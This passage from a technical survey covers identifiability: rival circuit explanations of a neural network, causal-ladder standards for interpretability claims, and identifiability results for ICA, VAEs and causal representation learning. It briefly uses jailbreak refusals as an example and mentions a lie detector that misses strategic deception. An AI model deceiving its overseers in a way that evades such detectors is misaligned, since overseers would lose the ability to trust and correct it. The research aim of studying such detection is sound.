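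The paper scores an explanation by its average error over a stated distribution of questions. If 30% of pictures show rectangles and a quarter of the questions force a to 1, the circuit with b alone has an average error of at least 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. Only the circuit with both units gets every question right. When at least one candidate is perfect, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, so an analyst can't make the explanation unique by asking fewer questions. The analyst knows which unit to force in this example, but finding the interventions that separate rival explanations in a large network is an open problem.

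Rival explanations can also predict different behavior on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on simple artificial tasks. In each task, several rules gave perfect accuracy on familiar inputs but different answers on unfamiliar ones. Attention patterns show how strongly a model draws on each position in its input. Patterns recorded only on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. But ablations, which disable a component to see what depends on it, showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted.

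Both sides can use this result. The models' internals contained information about unseen behaviour that accuracy on familiar inputs did not. But a pattern that played no causal role still predicted that behaviour well, as a pragmatist would expect. However, Li and colleagues could check their predictions on hundreds of similar models, which the overseer of a single frontier model does not have.

Uniqueness alone would not make an explanation reliable on new inputs either. Suppose an explanation's average loss is within ε₀ of the model's on the training distribution, but is higher than the model's by δ on some rare kind of input. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if those inputs come to make up an added share λ of the data, the explanation's excess loss is at least λδ − ε₀. With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, an added share of 20% gives an excess of at least 0.09.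 The bound holds even if only one explanation survives. The paper also claims that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, but the rectangle network with b deleted is a counterexample.

Joshi and colleagues use the problem of new inputs to argue against the pragmatists. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about deployment only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail in deployment. Google DeepMind concedes much of this, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so passes its benchmark while missing strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep testing on other distributions. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) also calls for explanations that predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail. Both camps want to exclude dangerous rival explanations, so their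 dispute is narrower than it looks. A test excludes only the rivals that fail it, while an identifiability theorem excludes every rival outside the equivalence class at once, but only if its assumptions hold for the model in question.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things before claiming to have found a mechanism. The first is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. The second is the intervention class, the set of manipulations the question involves, such as overwriting a layer's activations. The third is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

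Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Identifiability therefore depends on the available interactions. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model faces a larger equivalence class than a developer who can edit its activations.

To match claims with evidence, they use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

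| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | An analyst can read refusal off this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
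| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in that run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not justify a claim on the next. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 50 to 80 out of 100 harmful prompts. The model may have started refusing 30 more prompts, or it may have started refusing 40 more and complying with 10 that it used to refuse. The average effect is the same in both cases, but in the second the intervention made the model less safe on some prompts.

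Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about individual activations. An analyst can rerun the same prompt with and without a change to an activation and count how often the output changes, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To say what the model would have done if it had not represented the request as harmful, an analyst must assume how the activations encode harm and what else stays fixed.

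They also argue that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. A yes-or-no classifier needs the representation to be identified only up to an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift), because such a map keeps linearly separable groups separable. Steering may require identifying only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, while editing knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates. A monitor that flags dangerous requests can therefore work with much more ambiguity than an edit meant to remove one dangerous fact.

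In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. That count depends on interpreting verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which some authors may not intend.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They argue that validating a proposed mechanism does not by itself identify it, because a validation metric only measures what happened in a test. Concluding that the result points to one mechanism and no other requires an identification assumption. In one experiment they cite, changing the activations along the apparently correct direction altered behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

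Metrics can even look good where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They were trained to detect positive and negative film reviews in BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

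Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed assumptions in part. Five used a validation metric to support causal claims without separating validation from identification, and three more did so with caveats. In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. None had such a section, and either 19 or 26 substituted validation for identification, depending on how strictly one resolves the coders' disagreements.

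The larger audit is limited evidence despite its size. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has such a section. They also had low agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The audit of ten papers searched the main texts, but only one person coded it and the sample was not random.

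Under the norm that Lin and Liu propose, authors should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies the cause, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. They should also test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. For a well-known circuit in GPT-2, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel one. Lin and Liu admit that such sections could become boilerplate. Still, a developer who says that a training penalty made an explanation unique could hardly follow the norm without saying why that explanation should be true.

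### Comparing models without naming the explanation

An overseer who has audited one model may only want to know whether the findings carry over to its successor. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a high-level algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

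The procedure first makes variants of each model by altering components that earlier tests found irrelevant to the task. In each of n rounds, it checks whether the first model's representations are at least as close to its own variant's as to the second model's, then repeats the check with the models swapped. Closeness means how well linear maps convert the representations into each other, and s is the number of checks that pass across all rounds. If the models share an interpretation, each check should pass about half the time, so s/n is near 1. If they don't, a model's own variant is nearly always closer, so s/n is near 2. The score, 1 − |s/n − 1|, is therefore near 1 for a shared interpretation and near 0 for different ones.

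Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva also compared the older language model families GPT-2 and Pythia on a task of picking the right person's name. The averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13, which matches earlier circuit studies.

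The method doesn't require anyone to name an explanation, but it is still affected by the ambiguity of circuits. To generate variants, someone must first decide which components are irrelevant, and analysts who start from different valid circuits may decide differently. In the theory, the upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is the representation distance plus a term for how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ. If an interpretation is so coarse that very different networks implement it, similar representations therefore guarantee little. A high score also only supports applying an audit's conclusions about one model to another, and any mistakes in the audit carry over too.

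### Selecting an explanation or changing the network

Ordinary training rarely produces a network whose mechanisms have only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that none of the small networks they studied had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Models designed to be interpretable might have unique explanations more often, but in 2025 Google DeepMind saw no signs that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models.

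An analyst can, however, make an explanation unique by convention alone. The rule "keep the lowest-numbered unit" always selects unit a in the rectangle network. That explanation is unique but wrong about the network, because forcing b to 1 still changes the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats any restriction on the allowed explanations as an assumption that authors must report.

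Better rules for choosing between explanations might help identify the true one as well as settle ties. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two research groups published inconsistent mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. It proposes ranking rival explanations by explanatory virtues, which it defines as reliable indicators of truth. One is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that were unavailable when it was devised. Another is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit to the explanation increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. A third is simplicity, measured by the number of entities, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates it.

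Fruitfulness is the most useful of these to an overseer, because it favours explanations that correctly predict unseen behaviour. Simplicity is less reliable. In the four-unit XOR network, the circuit with k₁ and k₂ has a shorter description than the circuit with h₁ and h₂, because it needs one fewer constant, but it wrongly implies that the full network can do without h₂. In the rectangle network, simplicity gives no basis for choosing, because a and b are interchangeable.

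The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* doubts that such a ranking could identify a single correct explanation. It rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition and favours several, each suited to a different purpose. That is reasonable for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't help an auditor with two explanations that serve the same purpose at the same level and predict different answers when *a* is forced to 1.

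Training has an advantage over all these rules because it can change the network instead of choosing among descriptions of it. Once a penalty on nonzero weights has removed b's connection to the output, the circuit containing only a is correct under every intervention on the two units. A circuit that an analyst prunes from a finished model may behave differently from the model.

Even then, the explanation describes only the network's computation. Unit a might respond to rectangles, or to four bright corners that happened to appear with every rectangle in the training data. Deciding which the unit has learned to track requires assumptions about how the data arose.

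## Latent-variable models and the assumptions that make them identifiable

Structural identifiability depends on assumptions about how the data were generated, which researchers usually state as a latent-variable model. An unobserved process draws n latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and an unknown mixing function f turns them into the observed data, x = f(z). The goal is to recover z from x alone, up to harmless changes such as reordering the latents or rescaling each one separately. Most of the theory starts by assuming that the latents are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

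### Rotations and independent component analysis

Independence is not enough even for linear mixing if the latents are Gaussian (follow bell curves). Two independent Gaussian latents with mean 0 and variance 1 have the joint density

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Suppose the mixing function rotates them by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

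x₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Then x₁² + x₂² = z₁² + z₂², so x has the same density as z. A scatter plot shows the same round cloud before and after the rotation, and no amount of data reveals the angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by counting. Covariances completely describe a zero-mean Gaussian, and ten observed variables have only 55 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix.

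Suppose instead that each latent is uniform between −1 and 1, so the scatter plot of z is a filled square. The same rotation stands the square on one corner. The variables x₁ and x₂ are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. If x₁ = √2, both latents must equal 1, so x₂ must be 0. If x₁ = 0, x₂ can be anything from −√2 to √2. A learner who assumes independent latents can therefore turn the square until its sides line up with the axes. Quarter turns and reflections remain possible, but they only reorder the latents or flip their signs.

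Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to undo linear mixing. It first rescales the data so that the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation unknown. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible, because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. For two uniform latents scaled to variance 1, the blend cos θ·z₁ + sin θ·z₂ has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −1.2 when the blend is a single latent and −0.6 at 45 degrees. For Gaussian latents it is 0 at every angle, so ICA cannot determine the rotation.

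If at most one of the independent latents is Gaussian and the mixing matrix is invertible, ICA identifies the latents up to order and scale. Pierre Comon's 1994 proof made this result well known, though Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich had worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1950s. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, which considers a rotation A that turns one set of independent variables into another. The log of a joint density of independent variables is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. This forces AᵀDA to be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of each variable's log-density. For Gaussians, these derivatives all equal −1 everywhere, so AᵀDA is diagonal for every rotation. For other distributions, they vary from point to point, so the entries of D all differ at some point, and AᵀDA is diagonal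 there only if A just reorders the variables or flips their signs.

A developer can choose to run ICA, but whether the latents are independent and non-Gaussian is a fact about the data.

### Why nonlinear mixing defeats independence

When f can be any smooth invertible function, assuming that the latents are independent does little to narrow down what they are. Darmois found the basic construction that shows this in the early 1950s. If the two observed variables are height and weight, we can replace each person's weight with the share of people of the same height who weigh less. This share is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this share together also determine the original weight, so they qualify as independent latents that could have generated the data.

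Weight and relative height are another pair of independent variables that could account for the same data. One could also start from body-mass index, or any other smooth function of the two measurements, and construct an independent partner for it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full version 1999) that unrestricted mixing functions always allow infinitely many solutions, and they described how to construct families of them. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the components, because applying a separate nonlinear function to each coordinate can give it any chosen distribution.

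*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought this problem to the attention of deep-learning researchers. A representation is disentangled if changing one true latent changes only one coordinate of the representation. Many researchers had tried to learn such representations from unlabelled images with variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE is an autoencoder whose encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over the latents. Training pulls these distributions towards a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian.

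Locatello and colleagues proved that for any independent latents with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that blend every latent into every coordinate and yet leave the joint distribution unchanged. The proof has four steps, which work even for the uniform square:

1. Convert each latent to a uniform variable, using its cumulative distribution.
2. Convert each uniform variable to a standard Gaussian.
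3. Rotate the Gaussians, which does not change their distribution.
4. Undo the first two conversions.

For two latents that are uniform between 0 and 1, converting to Gaussian coordinates, rotating by 45 degrees and converting back leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. The same steps take (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), then to (0.91, −0.91) and finally to (0.82, 0.18). Increasing the first latent from 0.5 to 0.9 thus changes both new coordinates. This warp maps the square onto itself and leaves it evenly filled, whereas a plain rotation of the square would be detectable in the data. A decoder that undoes the warp before applying f generates exactly the same images, so no method can identify the true latents from the images alone.

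The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible f, but a particular method might still work on real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering six kinds of VAE, seven datasets of simple images and six strengths of regularization, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true latents.

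The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Runs with a good seed and a bad regularization strength often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good strength. These percentages depend on which methods and strengths the experimenters included, and six variants of a VAE may differ less than six unrelated methods would. But the effect of the seed is direct evidence against identifiability, since it appears between runs that differ only in their seed.

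Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to train many models and pick the best one without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores did not consistently predict disentanglement. The researchers also chose the best setting on one dataset and measure, then compared it with a randomly selected model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed.

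Most of the penalties in these methods push the latents sampled from the encoder's distribution to be independent, and they did. But researchers usually take the mean of that distribution as the representation, and with one exception its coordinates unexpectedly became more dependent as the penalty grew stronger. A developer who checked only the penalized quantity would have thought that training had succeeded.

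Locatello and colleagues conclude that a successful method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The model assumptions narrow the solutions that training can reach, and the data assumptions make those solutions match the true latents.

### Recording a variable that changes the latents

One way to rule out the warps is to observe an auxiliary variable u alongside each data point x, such as the time of a recording, a class label or the sound that accompanies an image. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) assumes that the latents are independent of one another given u, and that their distributions change with u.

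Two Gaussian latents show why this helps. Suppose both have variance 1 in setting A, while in setting B the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. Their joint distribution is round in A, so any rotation fits. In B it is elliptical, and the 45-degree rotation gives coordinates with a covariance of −1.5 instead of 0, so a learner that requires independence in both settings must reject that rotation. If both variances had risen to 4, the distribution would have stayed round and setting B would not have ruled out any rotation. Changing only the means does not help either, because a rotated pair of independent unit-variance Gaussians is still independent with unit variances, whatever the means.

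The same idea works for nonlinear mixing. Suppose the log-density of each latent has the form

log p(zᵢ | u) = bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(u)Tᵢ(zᵢ) + cᵢ(u).

This is an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. If only a Gaussian's variance changes, for instance, Tᵢ(zᵢ) is zᵢ². The log-density of the data is then

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(u)Tᵢ(zᵢ) + cᵢ(u)] + log |det J(x)|,

where z = f⁻¹(x) and the last term measures how much f⁻¹ stretches or squeezes space near x. That term is what gives an unknown f so much freedom to hide a warp. But f is the same in every setting, so subtracting the log-density at a reference setting u₀ removes the term along with every bᵢ:

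log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)]Tᵢ(zᵢ) + a constant.

Any other model that fits the data in all settings must give the same differences. With n + 1 settings, there are n such equations. If the matrix of differences in λ is invertible, solving them gives the true values of T as a linear function of the other model's values, plus a constant. This reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary nonlinear one to a linear one.

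The requirement that the matrix be invertible is the variability condition. It means that u must change the latents in enough different ways, so a hundred settings that all scale the latents together would not satisfy it. With k functions T per latent instead of one, nk + 1 settings are required, so ten latents whose means and variances both change require 21. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also prove a stronger theorem that does not assume the exponential form. It requires 2n + 1 settings that change the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities in linearly independent ways, and it identifies each latent up to an invertible function of that latent alone. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. With unlimited data, the hidden units it uses for this recover the latents.

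Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the same idea into a VAE. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior on the latents with one that depends on u. They show that a VAE with an unrestricted decoder is unidentifiable if its prior does not depend on an observed variable. With the conditional prior, the latents are identifiable up to the linear map above, and often up to just reordering and a separate function of each latent. This stronger result excludes cases in which, roughly, only the means change. Even then, if Tᵢ is zᵢ², for example, it may be possible to recover a latent's size but not its sign.

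Independence may matter less here than the name ICA suggests. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) derives the linear result from the exponential form of the prior alone, without assuming the latents are independent. To check whether the guarantee applies, a developer should therefore look first at how the latents' distributions change with u.

The iVAE's guarantee also depends on four practical conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists: an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latents given the data, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Discrete data are a further problem. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) notes that the first version of the iVAE paper claimed a proof for categorical data, which a later version removed because of a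 mistake. Lopez and colleagues give counterexamples for binary data and suspect that identifiability also fails for data with any fixed, finite set of outcomes. Text is data of this kind, so these theorems do not carry over directly to language models.

Work on finite datasets is at an early stage. In 2022, Qi Lyu and Xiao Fu proved the first finite-sample result for the contrastive method, with an error bound that shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a faster rate and a matching lower bound, under which halving the identification error takes about four times as much data. By that relationship, a hundredfold increase in data should cut the error by 90%, but the best tested configuration in the paper's own experiments implies a cut of about 0.6%. Jiang attributes the gap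 to imperfect optimization. If so, training is a more pressing obstacle than sample size.

The developer can record u, collect data from more settings and use a prior that depends on u, but no training choice can make the latents independent given u or make u affect all of them. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, point out that some latents may not change at all, as when the content of images stays the same while their style varies. Computing u from the data x does not help either, since Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that this can itself break the required independence.

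### Restricting the mixing function

Without an auxiliary variable, the developer can instead restrict f, but it is hard to find a restriction that excludes the warps and still allows interesting functions. If f must preserve both lengths and angles locally, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which rules out every nonlinear function. Requiring f to preserve only angles allows very few additional functions in three or more dimensions, as Joseph Liouville proved in the nineteenth century.

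Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, found a more useful restriction. They assume that f is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides its input space into regions and is a linear map plus a shift on each. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, compute exactly such functions. They also assume that the latents follow a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several Gaussian clusters. The latents need not be independent, and the learner need not know the number of clusters. Each further assumption shrinks the equivalence class:

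| Assumptions | What the data identify |
|---|---|
| Gaussian-mixture latents; f piecewise affine and, roughly, one-to-one on at least a small region | The distribution of the latents, up to an invertible affine map |
| Also: f continuous and one-to-one everywhere | The function f too, up to an affine map |
| Also: latents independent within each cluster, with two clusters whose variance ratios differ for every latent | The distribution of the latents, up to order, scale and shift |

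The proof uses the fact that a small part of a Gaussian mixture determines the rest. On a region where f is affine and one-to-one, the data look like a piece of an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values on any small region determine its values everywhere. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that this density determines the mixture's clusters. Two models that agree on the region must therefore have the same clusters up to an affine map.

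The final row of the table resembles the example with settings A and B, but it has clusters instead of settings, and the cluster each data point came from is unobserved. If one cluster has variances (1, 1) and another has (4, 1), the ratios 4 and 1 differ, so the rotation is no longer free.

Both main assumptions are necessary. If f(z) = |z|, a mixture with clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 gives the same data as one with clusters at −2, 1 and 3, provided that all clusters have the same weight and spread. No affine map turns one set of centres into the other. This f is piecewise affine, but it folds the line in two, so it is nowhere one-to-one in the required sense. Lopez and colleagues show what can go wrong when f can curve by rotating two Gaussian latents by an angle equal to a third latent. The joint distribution stays the same, but the first two coordinates are now functions of the third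 latent as well. Kivva and colleagues' theorem excludes this rotation because it is smooth but not piecewise affine.

That exclusion may be weaker in practice than it sounds. With enough pieces, a ReLU network can approximate a smooth twist as closely as desired, so it can blend the latents and still fit the data almost as well as the true model. The theorem rules out exact ties, but with finite data we can't distinguish an exact tie from a very close one. Kivva and colleagues leave open how much data is needed to recover the latents reliably. In practice, their result probably depends on training's tendency to find functions with few pieces.

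They simulated 50 models small enough for the likelihood to be computed accurately, and in every one the true parameters were the single best fit. They also trained a VAE with a mixture prior ten times on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After linear alignment, the latents from different runs had an average correlation of 0.91 with ReLU units and 0.94 with leaky ReLU units. Matching individual coordinates without that alignment gave only 0.70 and 0.69. The latent space was thus fairly consistent across runs but its axes were not, so an analyst who labelled single coordinates in one run could not safely reuse the labels in the next. Because the true latents of handwritten digits are unknown, the MNIST experiment measures statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability.

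Developers already choose ReLU units and mixture priors, but using ReLU units in a model does not make the process that generates the data piecewise affine. The brightness of a curved surface, for example, changes smoothly as a lamp moves. Kivva and colleagues warn that a common architecture may not be a realistic assumption about the data. Developers also set the number of latents in the model, but the right number depends on the data, and Lopez and colleagues show that their own guarantees fail when the two differ.

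### Assuming that each observation depends on few latents

The third approach limits which latents affect which observed variables. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each latent has at least two anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on that latent alone. In a collection of documents, an anchor feature might be a word that occurs only in one topic. The two anchors must depend on their latent through the same function, but that function can be nonlinear, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which variables are anchors. The latents may also be correlated, which is realistic for topics.

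The first step of the proof takes the anchors as known. Because each anchor is a noisy function of a single latent, it identifies that latent up to a function of itself. The second step is to find the anchors. If two variables depend on the same latent through the same function, and their noise is independent, they have the same covariance with every other variable. Anchors therefore appear as matching rows in the covariance matrix. Further assumptions prevent variables that depend on several latents from producing the same pattern by accident.

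Moran and colleagues implement the idea in a sparse VAE. For every observed variable, the model learns which latents the decoder may use, under a prior that pushes most of these connections to zero. They tested it on 1,000 simulated data points with two latents, whose correlation was 0.6, and seven observed variables:

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂, each with added noise.

The sparse VAE started with five latents, switched off three, and recovered the two real ones. An ordinary VAE recovered the second fairly well but not the first. No two of these observed variables depend on a latent through exactly the same function, so the sparse VAE succeeded here under looser conditions than the theorem's.

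Even with the constraint, the sparse VAE predicted held-out movie ratings and text better than the existing methods in the comparison. Training it takes more compute than training an ordinary VAE, because at each step the decoder has to run once for every observed variable instead of just once. Moran and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for images, since a given pixel shows different things in different pictures.

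A weaker requirement than anchors can be enough. In 2022 Yujia Zheng and colleagues introduced structural sparsity, which requires each latent to be the only one shared by some set of observed variables. Suppose x₁ depends on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₁ and z₃. There are no anchors, but x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃.

The proof works because blending latents adds dependencies. The three-variable example has six dependencies. If a rival model replaces z₂ with y = z₂ − z₁, then z₂ = y + z₁, so x₂ depends on z₁ as well as y and z₃, and the total rises to seven. Among the models that fit, the one with the fewest dependencies is therefore the true one, up to reordering the latents and applying a separate function to each. Dependencies could still cancel by coincidence, as when x₁ depends only on the difference between two latents. The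 theorem excludes this by requiring each observed variable's sensitivity to its latents to vary enough across the data.

Zheng and Zhang extend the result to data with more observed variables than latents, and they don't require every latent to satisfy the condition. Some latents may be dependent, or densely connected like a few speakers in a crowded room who reach every microphone while others reach only some. An auxiliary variable that changes these latents can separate them as a group from the rest, and structural sparsity can then identify the rest individually.

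They argue that the condition is easier to meet with many observed variables, as in an image with millions of pixels and a few dozen latents. That argument is weaker for scenes with moving objects, because their definition counts a pixel as depending on a latent if it does so for at least one value of the latents. An object that can appear anywhere can affect any pixel, depending on where the object is. If all the latents describe such objects, every pixel depends on every latent, and no set of pixels isolates a single latent.

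The theorem requires the learned model to have no more dependencies than the true process, so it needs a penalty on the number of dependencies, which a developer can add. Penalties used in practice encourage this but don't guarantee it. Training may leave many dependencies weak without removing them, as with the L1 penalty on small logic networks.

Developers can't control whether the true process is sparse, and a sparsity penalty can hide the fact that it isn't. Suppose two observed variables both equal z₁ + z₂ plus noise, and two others both equal z₁ − z₂ plus noise. The true latents have no anchors, but the sum and the difference each have two, so a sparse model that uses the sum and the difference as its latents fits the data perfectly. Retraining would recover these same latents every time, up to order and scale, and would never separate z₁ from z₂.

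## Causal representation learning and the use of interventions

Assuming independent latents makes proofs easier, but the quantities people want to recover from data often depend on one another. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror, which tend to appear in the same pictures. Causal representation learning therefore assumes a causal model of the latents. The model has a graph without loops, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and a rule that computes each latent from its direct causes (its parents) and an independent noise term. A mixing function then turns the latents into observed data. The learner sees only the data and tries to recover the latents, the graph and the mixing function.

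A single dataset is not enough to recover causally related latents. Suppose z₂ = z₁ + e₂, where the noise e₂ is independent of z₁. Another model can use z₁ and e₂ as its latents, with no causal link between them, and compute the sum in its mixing function. It generates the same data. Even when independent component analysis (ICA) works perfectly, it would return z₁ and e₂ here, not z₁ and z₂. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution".

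To reject the rival model, the learner needs data from an intervention on z₂ itself. If an experimenter sets z₂ independently of z₁, the arrow from z₁ to z₂ disappears. In the rival model, e₂ = z₂ − z₁ would then depend on z₁, which cannot be true in a model without arrows.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention replaces the rule for one or more latents and leaves the other rules and the mixing function as they were. Each intervention produces a separate dataset, called an environment. Most of the theorems below also use an observational dataset, which the experimenter collects without intervening. For the rule z₂ = z₁ + e₂, the main kinds are:

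| Intervention on z₂ | Example of a new rule |
|---|---|
| Soft: z₂ may still depend on z₁ | z₂ = 0.5z₁ + e₂ |
| Soft, changing only the noise | z₂ = z₁ + 2e₂ |
| Hard (or "perfect"): z₂ no longer depends on z₁ | z₂ = new noise, independent of z₁ |
| Do-intervention: a hard intervention that fixes the value | z₂ = 3 |

A single-variable intervention replaces one latent's rule, and a multi-variable intervention replaces several at once. In biology, the latents might be the concentrations of proteins in a cell, and each environment might expose cells to a different small molecule. Squires and colleagues note that such an intervention is single-variable only if the molecule disrupts one mechanism, and that many molecules disrupt more than one. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) add in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that genetic experiments often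 produce soft interventions, such as when RNA interference reduces a gene's expression.

### How an intervention exposes the mixing function

Take two independent latents with variance 1 and a linear mixing function x = Az = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the columns of A. The covariance matrix of x is

a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ.

An intervention that raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4 changes the covariance matrix from a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ to 4a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, a difference of 3a₁a₁ᵀ. If a₁ = (2, 1) and a₂ = (1, 1), the variances of x₁ and x₂ rise from 5 and 2 to 17 and 5, and their covariance rises from 3 to 9. These changes of 12, 3 and 6 are three times 2², 1² and 2 × 1, so a₁ must be (2, 1) or (−2, −1). Because the latents are independent, subtracting a₁a₁ᵀ from the original covariance matrix leaves a₂a₂ᵀ, a matrix of ones, which determines a₂ up to sign.

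Now suppose that z₁ causes z₂ through z₂ = z₁ + e₂, where e₂ has variance 1. Then

x = (a₁ + a₂)z₁ + a₂e₂,

and the same intervention changes the covariance matrix by 3(a₁ + a₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ. The learner now finds the vector (3, 2), which combines the direct effect of z₁ on the data with its effect through z₂. A model with no arrow, whose first column is (3, 2), fits equally well before and after the intervention. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind, in which a model with an arrow and a model without one have identical covariances in both environments.

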